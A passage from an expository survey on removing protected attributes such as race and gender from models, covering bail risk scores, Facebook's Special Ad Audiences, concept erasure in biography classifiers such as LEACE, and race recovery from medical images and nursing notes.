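Pope and Sydnor classify inputs as socially acceptable, unacceptable or contentious. Yang and Dobbie reject this sorting because people disagree about which inputs are acceptable, and an input that looks innocent can correlate strongly with race. They treat every input correlated with race as a possible proxy, and remove only the part of its weight that comes from standing in for race. This avoids an argument about each input, but they have to assume that the remaining weight is legitimate.

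### Biased arrests and other failures

That assumption is weakest when the model predicts arrests. Yang and Dobbie repeated their simulations to predict rearrest before the end of the case. The rearrest rate was 30% for black defendants and 19% for white defendants. The difference may partly reflect behaviour and partly reflect where police look for crime.

As with the raters who disliked the school itself, holding race constant removes only the bias tied directly to race. If officers patrol poor areas more heavily, or stop men they have arrested before, that bias enters the weights on county income and past convictions and stays in the score. Real policing probably involves both kinds of bias. Yang and Dobbie say that their methods do not correct a mismeasured target, and that designers should look for a better one.

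Their other method, in the last row of the table, might help a little. It learns the weights from white defendants only and applies them to everyone, on the theory that white men's arrests are a more accurate record of what they did. With rearrest as the target and half of defendants released, this method would free 7,600 more black defendants than leaving race out would, while the method that holds race constant would free 3,300 more. One would expect the larger number if arrest data exaggerate black defendants' offending, but it could have other causes, since the true offending rates are unknown.

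Training a risk model on white defendants corrects its weights but doesn't remove bias from the criminal records it uses as inputs. If heavier policing has led to three convictions for a black man where a white man would have had one for the same conduct, the model still counts all three.

Missed court dates seem to be a less biased target to predict, since a court records them and an officer's suspicion plays no direct part. Past missed dates are more problematic as an input. Each one adds 2.4 points to the predicted risk, and black defendants average 1.89 of them while white defendants average 0.86. That difference contributes about 2.5 points to the gap in average scores, more than any other input. But people can only miss a court date if they have been charged with something. Dividing the average number of missed dates by the average number of earlier convictions gives 0.66 for both groups.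 This comparison is crude because it ignores cases that ended without a conviction, but it suggests that the input largely measures how often the courts have dealt with someone. If biased policing inflated that number, no change to the race field can remove the inflation.

The separability condition also fails in New York, because several inputs predict risk differently for black and white defendants. A property charge raises the predicted risk by 2.6 points when the model is trained on white defendants, but lowers it by 1.3 points when the model is trained on everyone. Age matters less than half as much for white defendants. Three-quarters of the sample is black, so the weights from the full sample mostly reflect black defendants. Designers must choose which group's pattern to apply to everyone, and the choice can reverse the result. When the simulated judge releases 70% of defendants, he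 releases slightly fewer black men using the model trained only on white defendants than using a model that leaves race out.

The data also cover only defendants whom judges released, about 85% of those with a bail hearing. If judges were stricter with one group, the defendants they released from it are a skewed sample of that group, and the 3.5-point direct effect may be wrong. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull address this by comparing lenient and strict bail judges who received similar cases more or less at random. They use the differences between these judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. They find that in New York, an algorithm that was never trained on race treats black and white defendants differently even when both would behave the same way after release.

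The method also has problems with flexible models. The legal scholar Talia Gillis tried it with lasso regression, which drops inputs that add little to the prediction. The lasso kept race in some random samples of the training data and dropped it in others, so the correction varied from sample to sample. Yang and Dobbie answer that designers can first adjust each input for race and then give the model only the adjusted inputs.

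That answer undermines their own case. Black defendants in the data average 2.29 earlier misdemeanour convictions and white defendants 1.09. After the adjustment, a man with three convictions is 0.71 above his group's average if he is black and 1.91 above it if he is white. Two men with identical records would get different inputs because of their race, and scoring them would require knowing their race. The original method was attractive because it gave identical records the same inputs and could score people without knowing their race.

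### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

New York's model had eleven inputs. Facebook had a record of what its users did online.

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let an advertiser upload a list of people, called a source audience, and found other users who resembled them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the company in 2018 over discrimination in housing ads. In the March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to change the tool for ads about housing, jobs and credit. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, could not use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code or the "interested in" field. It could still use country, region, profession and field of study, and Facebook said the tool looked for similar online behaviour.

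Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether this made the audiences less skewed. They built source audiences from public voter records, which list each voter's age and gender. Each list had 10,000 people with a known mix, such as all women or 60% men. They created one audience from each list with the old tool and one with the new, showed both the same generic advertisement for Google Search, and used Facebook's statistics to find out who had seen it.

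When the source list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the old tool and 91.2% through the new one. When the list contained only men, men made up over 99% with the old tool and over 95% with the new. Switching the list from all women to all men raised the share of men by about 95 percentage points with the old tool and 86 with the new, so deleting gender and the related fields removed about a tenth of the skew.

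Age hardly changed either. A source list of 18- to 24-year-olds produced audiences with an average age of about 22 under both tools.

Facebook does not report the race of people who see an ad, so the researchers estimated it using North Carolina's voter records, which include race. They made one list of 900,000 black voters and another of 900,000 white voters, then checked how far Facebook's estimate of an audience's size dropped when they excluded each list. The drop shows how many people on the list were in the audience.

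| Source list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The safest reading is that the racial skew barely changed between the old tool and the new one. In the first test, it grew. Starting from black voters, the old tool was 3.8 times as likely to include a black voter from the voter lists as a white one, and the new tool was 5.1 times as likely. Starting from white voters, the ratio in favour of white voters rose from 2.5 to 3.4. Sapiezynski and colleagues describe the new tool's skew as perhaps slightly smaller, and it was slightly smaller when they repeated the test with twenty fresh source lists for each race. Most people in each audience lived outside North Carolina or were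 missing from the voter lists, and their racial mix is unknown. For party registration, the same method gives almost identical ratios under the two tools.

The source lists make this a severe test. The people on an all-female list were otherwise a random selection of women, so the main thing they had in common was the attribute Facebook had deleted. A tool that looks for what people on a list share will therefore look for signs of gender. In effect, the audit measured how well gender can be recovered from online behaviour, and showed that behaviour reveals it almost as well as the gender field does. A real advertiser's customers have other things in common, which could weaken the effect.

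The team therefore also posed as an employer, Facebook, looking for people like its current staff. They generated every possible address of two to five letters ending in "@fb.com", more than 12 million, and Facebook matched about 11,000 of them to users. They made a comparison list from random phone numbers, then targeted the same job ad at a Special Ad audience built from each list. Men made up 88% of those who saw the ad in the audience based on Facebook employees, compared with 54% in the other audience. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% and 15%, respectively.

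This test did not include a Lookalike audience for comparison, so it cannot show how much the deleted fields would have added. But an employer who trusted the new tool to avoid discrimination would have shown the job mostly to young men. Facebook had deleted the fields it promised to delete, and Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse it of breaking the settlement.

Deleting race from the inputs left about a tenth of its direct effect in New York, while deleting gender left about nine-tenths of the gender skew on Facebook. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to be meaningful anyway. Deleting an attribute removes most of its influence when the other inputs are few and reveal little about it, but has little effect when they record thousands of small choices.

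### Measuring who sees the ad

Skew could also enter after Facebook had chosen the audience. Sapiezynski and colleagues targeted different job ads at the same Special Ad audience, built from the random phone numbers. The people who saw an ad for supermarket jobs were 72% women, and those who saw an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were 66% men. Facebook's delivery system decides which eligible users see an ad partly by estimating who will find it relevant, and removing fields from the audience tool doesn't change that step.

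In June 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, reached another settlement, this time with the US Justice Department, and agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences and to correct the delivery of housing ads directly. It began using the Variance Reduction System for this in 2023. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares their sex and estimated race with those of everyone eligible to see it. If the two groups differ, the system adjusts the ad's bids for further views so that the people who see the ad more closely match those eligible to see it.

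The newer system reverses the 2019 approach of Special Ad Audiences, which restricted the inputs without checking the outcome. It leaves the inputs alone and instead measures and reduces the outcome gap, which requires estimating the race of people who never stated it. But it measures that gap relative to the eligible audience. If an advertiser could still build an audience from Facebook's employees, the system could deliver the ad evenly within that audience and still show it mostly to men. Correcting delivery therefore didn't make it safe to keep the old audience tool.

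### Whether the law allows the correction

Every remedy in this section requires data on the protected attribute. Fitting a model with race and checking a model for proxies both require records of race. Sapiezynski and colleagues could study race only because North Carolina's voter records include it.

American law makes such files risky to use. Courts apply strict scrutiny when the government classifies people by race, so the classification must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Yang and Dobbie argue that training with race should not count as such a classification, because two people who differ only in race get the same score. They compare it to the census, which collects data on race but does not use it to decide how anyone is treated. As of 2020, they knew of nobody who used either of their methods, which they attributed to the belief that any use of race is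 illegal.

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) include this kind of model among the remedies that lawmakers could require, but concede that "in a very real sense, the process explicitly discriminates" to stop discrimination from having its effect. The Supreme Court has since become less receptive to such remedies, and in 2023 it ruled against race-conscious university admissions in the *Students for Fair Admissions* cases. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes limiting the proxies instead. Lawmakers would cap how much proxy power a model's variables may have, and tighten the caps as courts learn more. Measuring that power would still require data on race.

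Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat people differently by race, and since 1991 its text has also forbidden practices that disproportionately harm a group without a business need. These two rules can conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no black candidate would have been immediately eligible for promotion. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was unlawful treatment by race, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. An employer who corrects a hiring model before using it is probably in a better position than one who discards the results afterwards. The statute also forbids rescoring tests by race, which is a serious problem for the adjusted inputs that Yang and Dobbie suggest for flexible models.

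Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination, generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, as Yang and Dobbie point out. Most lenders therefore could not carry out the first step of Pope and Sydnor's method, which requires that information. They also have less reason to try now that the rule no longer has an effects test. A lender that never looks for proxies is now safer legally than one that finds some and keeps them, because keeping a known proxy could be evidence of intent to discriminate.

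The European Union's AI Act addresses the conflict in Article 10(5), which, in the text adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not among the special categories the article covers, so European developers can use them under the ordinary data protection rules.

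## Occupation classifiers trained on biographies without gender words

An English biography reveals its subject's gender through the first name and words like "he" and "she", and less obviously through the rest of the text, so there is no single gender field to delete. In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues deleted the obvious words from hundreds of thousands of biographies and measured how occupation classifiers used the remaining text. Researchers in 2026 still use their data to test ways of removing gender from text.

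### Deleting the names and pronouns

The team searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name, the words "is a" and a job title. They collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, and used the pronouns to identify each person's gender. A classifier then predicted the occupation from the text after the opening sentence.

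De-Arteaga and colleagues built three kinds of classifier. One registers only which words occur, another averages numerical representations of the words, and the third is a neural network that reads the words in order. They trained each kind once on the full text and once with training-time redaction, which removed the person's first name and eleven gendered words (he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms).

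Their outcome gap is the difference between women's and men's true positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. With the gender words present, the gap closely followed the make-up of the occupation: women did worse than men where they were rare and better where they were common. The correlation between the gap and the share of women was 0.85, 0.86 and 0.82 for the three classifiers. After the deletion it was 0.74, 0.71 and 0.74, while accuracy stayed about the same. The gaps also shrank, though some remained very large. (The correlations show how closely the gaps follow the share of women, not how big the gaps are.)

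In the earlier example of the employer and the school, the model copied a penalty that raters had added to the record. Nobody added one here, since the job titles are what people said they did. Gender affects the predictions because it is informative. A biography that mentions patients and an operating theatre could belong to a nurse or a surgeon, and if its subject is a woman, "nurse" is more likely to be correct. A model trained to minimise errors will use gender, and will rely on other clues to it when the pronouns are missing.

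The redacted biographies still contain information about gender. To measure how well gender could be recovered, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict it from the redacted text, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations so that occupation couldn't be used to predict gender. The simplest classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. By the formula from the employer example, predictions this accurate explain 10% to 13% of the variance in gender. The researchers also plotted every word's correlation with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

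The neural network gives each word a weight that roughly indicates how much it contributes to the prediction. After the deletion, the weight of "women" increased for every occupation, and the weights of "husband" and "wife" also increased. Similarly, the school's weight increased when the employer deleted the group field.

The team then tested the network trained on redacted text on biographies that still contained "she". It put much more weight on the word than the network trained on the full text did, although the word was absent from the biographies it was trained on. The numerical representations of words, which came from other text, presumably place "she" close to words such as "woman" that the network had learned to use. An organisation that redacts its training data but not the biographies it later scores could therefore increase the influence of gender.

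### How a gap compounds

Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier, trained on biographies that included gender words, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would identify about 606 of the 854 men and 80 of the 146 women. If a recruiter contacted all the surgeons it correctly identified, 11.6% of them would be women.

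Each use of the classifier multiplies the ratio of women to men by the ratio of their true positive rates, here 54.5/71, or 0.77. When the rarer gender also has the lower rate, its share falls. If the people found in one round were the only candidates in the next, and the rates stayed the same, women would make up about 9% of the surgeons after two rounds and 4% after five. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' simulations, the gap between the rates also widens as the share of women falls, which speeds up the decline.

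No real profession works quite like that, because new surgeons qualify every year whether or not a classifier correctly identified existing surgeons. The single-step drop from 14.6% to 11.6% is more credible. It comes from a classifier whose input included gender words, and deleting those words narrows such gaps but doesn't reliably close them.

In a counterfactual test, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, swapped the other gender words for their opposites and checked whether the predicted occupation changed. The prediction changed for between 4.6% and 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier. A classifier working on redacted text would pass this test automatically, because redaction removes the words being swapped. It would pass even if it relied heavily on "husband", which is neither swapped nor redacted.

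### Training against an adversary

If too many words reveal gender to delete them all, an alternative is to leave the text unchanged and remove information about gender from the model's internal representation. A neural network converts a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, and bases its prediction on that list. If the list contained no information about gender, the prediction could not depend on gender.

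One way to achieve this is adversarial training, which Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested on Twitter messages. Their model has three parts. An encoder turns a tweet into numbers, a classifier uses them to predict whether the tweet is positive or negative, and an adversary uses the same numbers to predict the writer's race. (The race labels were themselves estimates, based on location and dialect.) The adversary learns to predict race as well as it can. The encoder and the classifier learn to minimise

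error on sentiment − λ × the adversary's error on race

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. In practice, the training procedure reverses the sign of the adversary's corrections before they reach the encoder, so whatever would help the adversary gets weaker.

The procedure seemed to work, since half the tweets came from each race and the adversary was right only 49.0% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, to predict race from its output. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same tweets, but it was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the adversarial training. An attacker had reached 64.5% without adversarial training, so the procedure removed some of the information but far from all. In the tests on the writers' gender and age, it lowered the attacker's accuracy by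 only about 2 points.

The adversary's score was misleading because the encoder kept changing as the adversary trained. The encoder can defeat the current adversary by rearranging the information instead of deleting it, and an attacker trained on the frozen encoder can then learn the new arrangement. Elazar and Goldberg found that attackers also succeeded on the encoder's training tweets, so the encoder had not merely memorised how to hide race in those tweets. Rare words seem to explain part of the leak, since the tweets that attackers consistently got right contained rarer words, which the encoder had few chances to learn to neutralise during training.

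Stronger adversaries gave mixed results. Training against five at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the model failed to learn sentiment at all. When Elazar and Goldberg correlated sentiment with race, putting 80% of one race in one class and 20% in the other, larger adversaries removed less information about race than the standard one. They advise against trusting the adversary's own score and recommend testing with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data.

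### Removing a direction

Representations of single words, called word embeddings, had a similar problem. An embedding is a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, and words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. Bolukbasi and colleagues had defined a word's gender bias by how far it lies along the line from "she" to "he". As a remedy, they set that component to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother".

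In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words by that measure and used an algorithm to split their corrected embeddings into two clusters. The clusters matched the original bias of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. "Nurse" was no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words then predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. Accuracy was 96.5% for a different method, which tries to confine gender to a single coordinate during training and then drops that coordinate.

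These tests used the most biased words in the vocabulary, which makes clustering easier. Some of the similarity also comes from the words' meanings, since nurses are caregivers, and no method could remove it without damaging the embedding. But Gonen and Goldberg are still right that a classifier trained on biased résumés could learn to score some stereotyped words higher than others, and that the corrected embeddings would let it extend this pattern to words it had not seen.

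The line from "she" to "he" was a guess about where gender is stored. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, replaces the guess with a calculation and a proof. A linear predictor multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. After LEACE, no linear predictor of the attribute can achieve a lower average error than the best constant guess, for any convex measure of error. (Convex measures include those that standard training methods minimise, such as squared error.)

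The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output for women equals its output for the average of women's representations, and likewise for men. With a convex measure of error, replacing each person's output with their group's average output cannot increase the average error. If both groups have the same average representation, that replacement gives everyone the same output, so the predictor cannot beat a constant. Conversely, if no linear predictor beats a constant, the group averages must be equal. Linear erasure therefore means making the group averages equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible average change to the representations. It rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated, removes the direction that correlates with the attribute, and undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, it removes only one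 direction out of, say, 768.

A representation can have the same average for men and women and still reveal gender. Suppose it is a single number, which is 0 for every man and either −1 or +1, equally often, for women. Both averages are 0, so the guarantee holds and a standard linear classifier learns nothing about gender. But a classifier that squares the number identifies everyone correctly. If there are as many women as men, even a simple cut-off that labels everyone above 0.5 a woman is right 75% of the time. The guarantee allows this because the share of correct answers is not a convex measure.

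Belrose and colleagues do not offer a nonlinear version of their method. They conjecture that hiding an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without badly damaging the representation is intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

### What linear erasure did to the predictions

The LEACE team tested their method on the biographies, using representations from BERT, a 2018 language model. A logistic regression predicted occupation with 79.3% accuracy, and its typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates was 19.8 percentage points. After the team used LEACE to erase gender information from the representations, the same classifier had an accuracy of 77.3% and a gap of 8.4 points. Refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised its accuracy to 78.1% and the gap to 15.8 points.

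The first result appears to come from a classifier that learned its weights before the erasure, which makes it a form of decision-time redaction. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations makes it training-time redaction. Both classifiers used the same erased representations, but decision-time redaction removed 58% of the gap and training-time redaction removed only 20%. As with the employer's school, adjusting the weights after redaction restores some of the influence through the remaining information. Anyone who releases erased representations for others to train on should expect the smaller reduction.

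A linear classifier can still have a gap despite the guarantee, for two reasons. The guarantee makes the average score for each occupation equal for men and women, but the classifier picks the highest of 28 scores, and that step is not linear. Those averages also cover people in all occupations, while the gap is measured between men and women in the same occupation.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this difference matters whenever the attribute and the task are associated. Suppose that 80% of the men in a data set are surgeons and the rest nurses, while 20% of the women are surgeons and the rest nurses. A useful score gives surgeons 10 points more than nurses of the same gender. If male nurses score 0, the men's average is 8. Linear erasure requires the women's average to be 8 as well, which is possible only if female nurses score 6 and female surgeons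 16:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Women | 6 | 16 | 8 |

Across the whole data set, a linear probe (a classifier trained to detect gender) fails to detect it. But among people in the same occupation, the score now reveals gender completely. It also separates male surgeons from female nurses by only 4 points instead of 10, so the erasure has made the classifier worse at classifying occupations. In general, a linear score cannot at once satisfy the guarantee, distinguish the occupations, and have the same average for men and women within each occupation.

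*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposed a variant of LEACE that preserves the representation's covariance with the task label. He and colleagues show that this variant faces the same conflict, because keeping the task signal means the attribute must remain detectable within at least one task class. Their own variant removes the attribute separately within each class but doesn't hide it overall. In the example, men and women in the same job would then have equal average scores, and the score would reveal gender only as far as the job does. This is arguably the better aim for an occupation classifier, although fitting the eraser requires data that record both gender and occupation.

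### Probes that find nothing

He and colleagues tested their argument on images rather than biographies. In a set of chest X-rays, 88% of images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. After LEACE, an attacker trying to detect the tube did worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis. The tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis, though an auditor could easily have taken the attacker's poor result as proof of removal. The same kind of leak persisted in all four models the team tested on celebrity photographs.

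They also point out that a linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE scores exactly at chance by construction. It would do so even if the attribute were easy to recover from new data or with a nonlinear probe, so the score is not evidence that the attribute was removed. A failed probe is evidence only about probes of the same kind on the same population.

Probes can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may ignore an attribute that a probe recovers easily. This possibility matters for race in medical images.

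### Nonlinear erasure and its price

Several methods are designed to hide the attribute from nonlinear probes as well. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that strong erasure often requires removing a large part of the representation, which can make the rest less useful. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested earlier nonlinear methods on the biographies and could still recover gender at 8 points above chance after applying the best one. The figure rose to 14 points when BERT had first received extra training on occupations.

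Obliviator minimises a measure of statistical dependence that reaches zero only if the representation and the attribute, here gender, are fully independent. It works in many small steps, each designed to preserve information about occupation. It reduces the accuracy of predicting gender to near chance, but on BERT it also considerably reduces the accuracy of predicting occupation.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduced that drawback in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train an encoder to compress the representation into a code, and a decoder to rebuild the original from the code and the person's gender. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty discourages dependence between the code and gender. The table compares the methods at similar levels of erasure. Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the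 time.

| Language model | Gender recovered | Occupation accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The higher Obliviator figures come from a version that uses the occupation labels during erasure, which Simai and colleagues' method doesn't need. For BERT, 74% is perhaps 5 points below the accuracy from the untouched representation, judging by the LEACE test, though the two set-ups differ. The LLaMA row has the best accuracy, but gender prediction there is still 9 points above chance. Simai and colleagues ran each method with five random starting points and reported the run with the best balance of accuracy and erasure, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

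Their probes are fairly demanding. Each has five hidden layers, where much earlier work used one, and they report the most successful of three attempts. They also prove that no probe could recover gender if the method achieved both perfect reconstruction and full independence. But the theorem assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the text, which is false for biographies of nurses and surgeons. Ordinary training is also not guaranteed to achieve either perfect reconstruction or full independence. In a simulation where the assumption failed, the method still hid the attribute but also lost the information entangled with it.

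Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced accuracy only slightly on DeepSeek when they used the occupation labels. They suggest that the trade-off between erasure and accuracy reflects how a particular model stores information, "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". This is only partly right. If predictions are independent of gender, the classifier must label men and women as surgeons at the same rate, which a perfectly accurate classifier cannot do where most surgeons are men. A classifier that already makes mistakes may be able to do so without losing accuracy, so better representations reduce the loss but can't always eliminate it.

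### Whether the decisions change

If the representation of a biography were fully independent of gender, a classifier that received only that representation could not label men and women as surgeons at different rates. Akbari and colleagues tested this on classifying the sentiment of tweets. As the erasure progressed, the gaps between the two dialect groups in predictions and in true positive rates both narrowed.

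Tweets were a favourable test because race and sentiment are only weakly related in them. In the biographies, gender and occupation are strongly related, and He and colleagues prove that making predictions independent of gender then prevents equal treatment within occupations. A useful classifier that labels equal proportions of men and women as surgeons must either recognise male and female surgeons at different rates or mistake male and female non-surgeons for surgeons at different rates. Perfect erasure therefore cannot guarantee that the gap De-Arteaga and colleagues measured will close, and could reverse it. Simai and colleagues state that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

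When erasure is partial, a low probe score is even weaker evidence that the cue no longer influences decisions. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, notes that an erased cue may still affect the decision even when a linear probe finds almost no trace of it in a representation. The cue may be stored nonlinearly or spread over other parts of the network, or later computation may already have incorporated it. The last possibility is a particular concern for developers who erase demographic directions inside a language model that screens job applicants.

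LEACE provides the clearest case in the biographies of an influence surviving redaction. After it erased gender from the representations, a linear probe could no longer detect gender, but a classifier retrained on them kept four-fifths of the original gap between men and women in how often it recognised their occupations. Measuring the remaining gap took one extra logistic regression.

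## Medical images and notes with race removed

Models trained on chest X-rays predict patients' race very accurately, even though the images have no name, pronoun or race field to delete and radiologists generally believe they cannot tell race from them. Whether a model trained to detect disease also uses race is a separate question that is harder to answer.

### Race in scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The chest X-rays came from three collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory University in Atlanta. The study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports a total of about 240,000 patients. The team also used X-rays of hands and necks, chest CT scans and mammograms.

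The AUC for predicting race was 0.91 to 0.99 from X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 from chest CT and 0.81 from mammograms. The chest models remained accurate on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

The researchers then looked for what the models were using to identify race in the images. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a patient's diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together reached 0.65, while the images gave more than 0.95. Predictions from the images were about as accurate for patients with no disease finding, and dimming the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density had little effect.

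Degrading the images also did little to hide race. One filter removed the large shapes and kept the fine texture. Race was still easy to predict even when the researchers could no longer see any anatomy. The opposite filter reduced accuracy substantially only once the images were badly blurred. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and predictions were better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels.

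The team also divided each X-ray into nine squares. In the preprint, blacking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Training on a single square gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, about 0.81 for the middle row and 0.60 to 0.75 for the bottom row. Most regions of an X-ray reveal race, so the image encodes it redundantly.

### Nursing notes without the race words

*Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could predict patients' race from nursing notes after explicit mentions of race were removed. The notes covered about 58,000 Black and white patients at two hospitals, one in Boston and one in New York. The researchers deleted "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". From the New York notes, they also removed neighbourhoods, area codes and hospital names that revealed race. Models still predicted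 race with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

Some of the words that predicted race were medical, such as "sickle" and "asthma", and some were personal, such as "baptist" and "kosher". "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" predicted white patients, perhaps because nurses miss these signs on darker skin. The strongest predictor of Black patients in Boston was "mongolian", presumably from "Mongolian spot", a birthmark common in babies with darker skin. A longer list of banned words would have removed "mongolian", but deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race only lowered the Boston AUC to 0.73.

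Adam and colleagues also simulated the harm this could do by giving a random half of 4,028 patients a fictitious condition and making treatment less common for the Black patients who had it. A model trained on the redacted notes reproduced about a third of the disparity. A 10-point gap in treatment became a 3-point gap in recommendations, and a 30-point gap became one of nearly 10 points. The formula from the employer example predicts a similar fraction, because an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to explaining roughly a third of the variance in race when the two groups are the same size.

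The team then showed ten redacted notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. The physicians described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. Adam and colleagues conclude that models can identify race from notes where human experts cannot.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the ten notes so that their model was right about four, wrong about four and undecided on two. The model therefore did no better than the physicians on those notes. The most accurate models also used all of a patient's notes at once, while the physicians judged single notes. For scans, Gichoya and colleagues did not test radiologists and relied on the common belief that they cannot see race.

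Even so, a model may be able to infer race from material in which a person cannot see it. The networks trained on many thousands of labelled examples, whereas radiologists have no reason to practise guessing race. The earlier experiments on people, such as the one measuring how often NIH reviewers recognised black applicants after redaction, therefore don't show what a model could infer from the same pages. An organisation that replaces human reviewers with a model would have to use a model to measure again how well race can be recovered. It also could not rely on a doctor to notice if a diagnosis depended on race, because the doctor would not see race in the image.

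### What carries the signal

Later studies have partly explained how models predict race from medical images. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the signal lies in the shades of grey instead of the anatomy, and found that a model can predict race from a count of how many pixels have each shade, with no information about where those pixels are.

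Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical factors such as the direction of the beam also contribute substantially to models' recognition of race. Technicians often X-ray patients from the front when they are too ill to stand and from the back otherwise, so the view can become a proxy for race if racial groups differ in how often they get each one. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that models predicted age and sex well but race poorly, and that the race predictions apparently relied on known confounders.

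In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to describe the cues in words. They trained a network to predict race from X-rays and selected the images it classified as white or Asian with over 95% confidence. An AI system then described how the two sets differed. The white set had more implanted devices and more abnormalities, such as large hernias. Seven of the ten main features of the Asian set amounted to normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs.

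Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction depends largely on non-biological confounders, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. Their system's top answer was right for only 47% of the image sets in their benchmark, and the system can describe only things that have names in radiology. Devices and disease also can't explain most of the earlier result from Gichoya and colleagues, who could predict race in patients with no findings. They also found that diagnostic labels alone, including one for medical devices, predicted race poorly.

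If the signal is partly in the background, cropping the image to the lungs should weaken it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained disease models on Boston X-rays and measured how well race could be predicted from the models' internal features. Cropping made no difference on Boston images. On Stanford images, it lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered the AUC for race to 0.566, but it also lowered diagnostic AUC from 0.742 to 0.696. Sutariya and Petersen call cropping an effective strategy, though a drop of 0.03 at one of two hospitals is modest.

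No study has yet explained how models can predict race from medical images with an AUC above 0.95. The signal seems to combine many weak clues, so nobody can identify a part of the image to redact.

### Whether disease models use race

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, showed that disease models were more likely to call ill patients healthy if the patients were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid. Banerjee and colleagues suggested a mechanism. They froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its features. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the group. They concluded that such models probably learn cues to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

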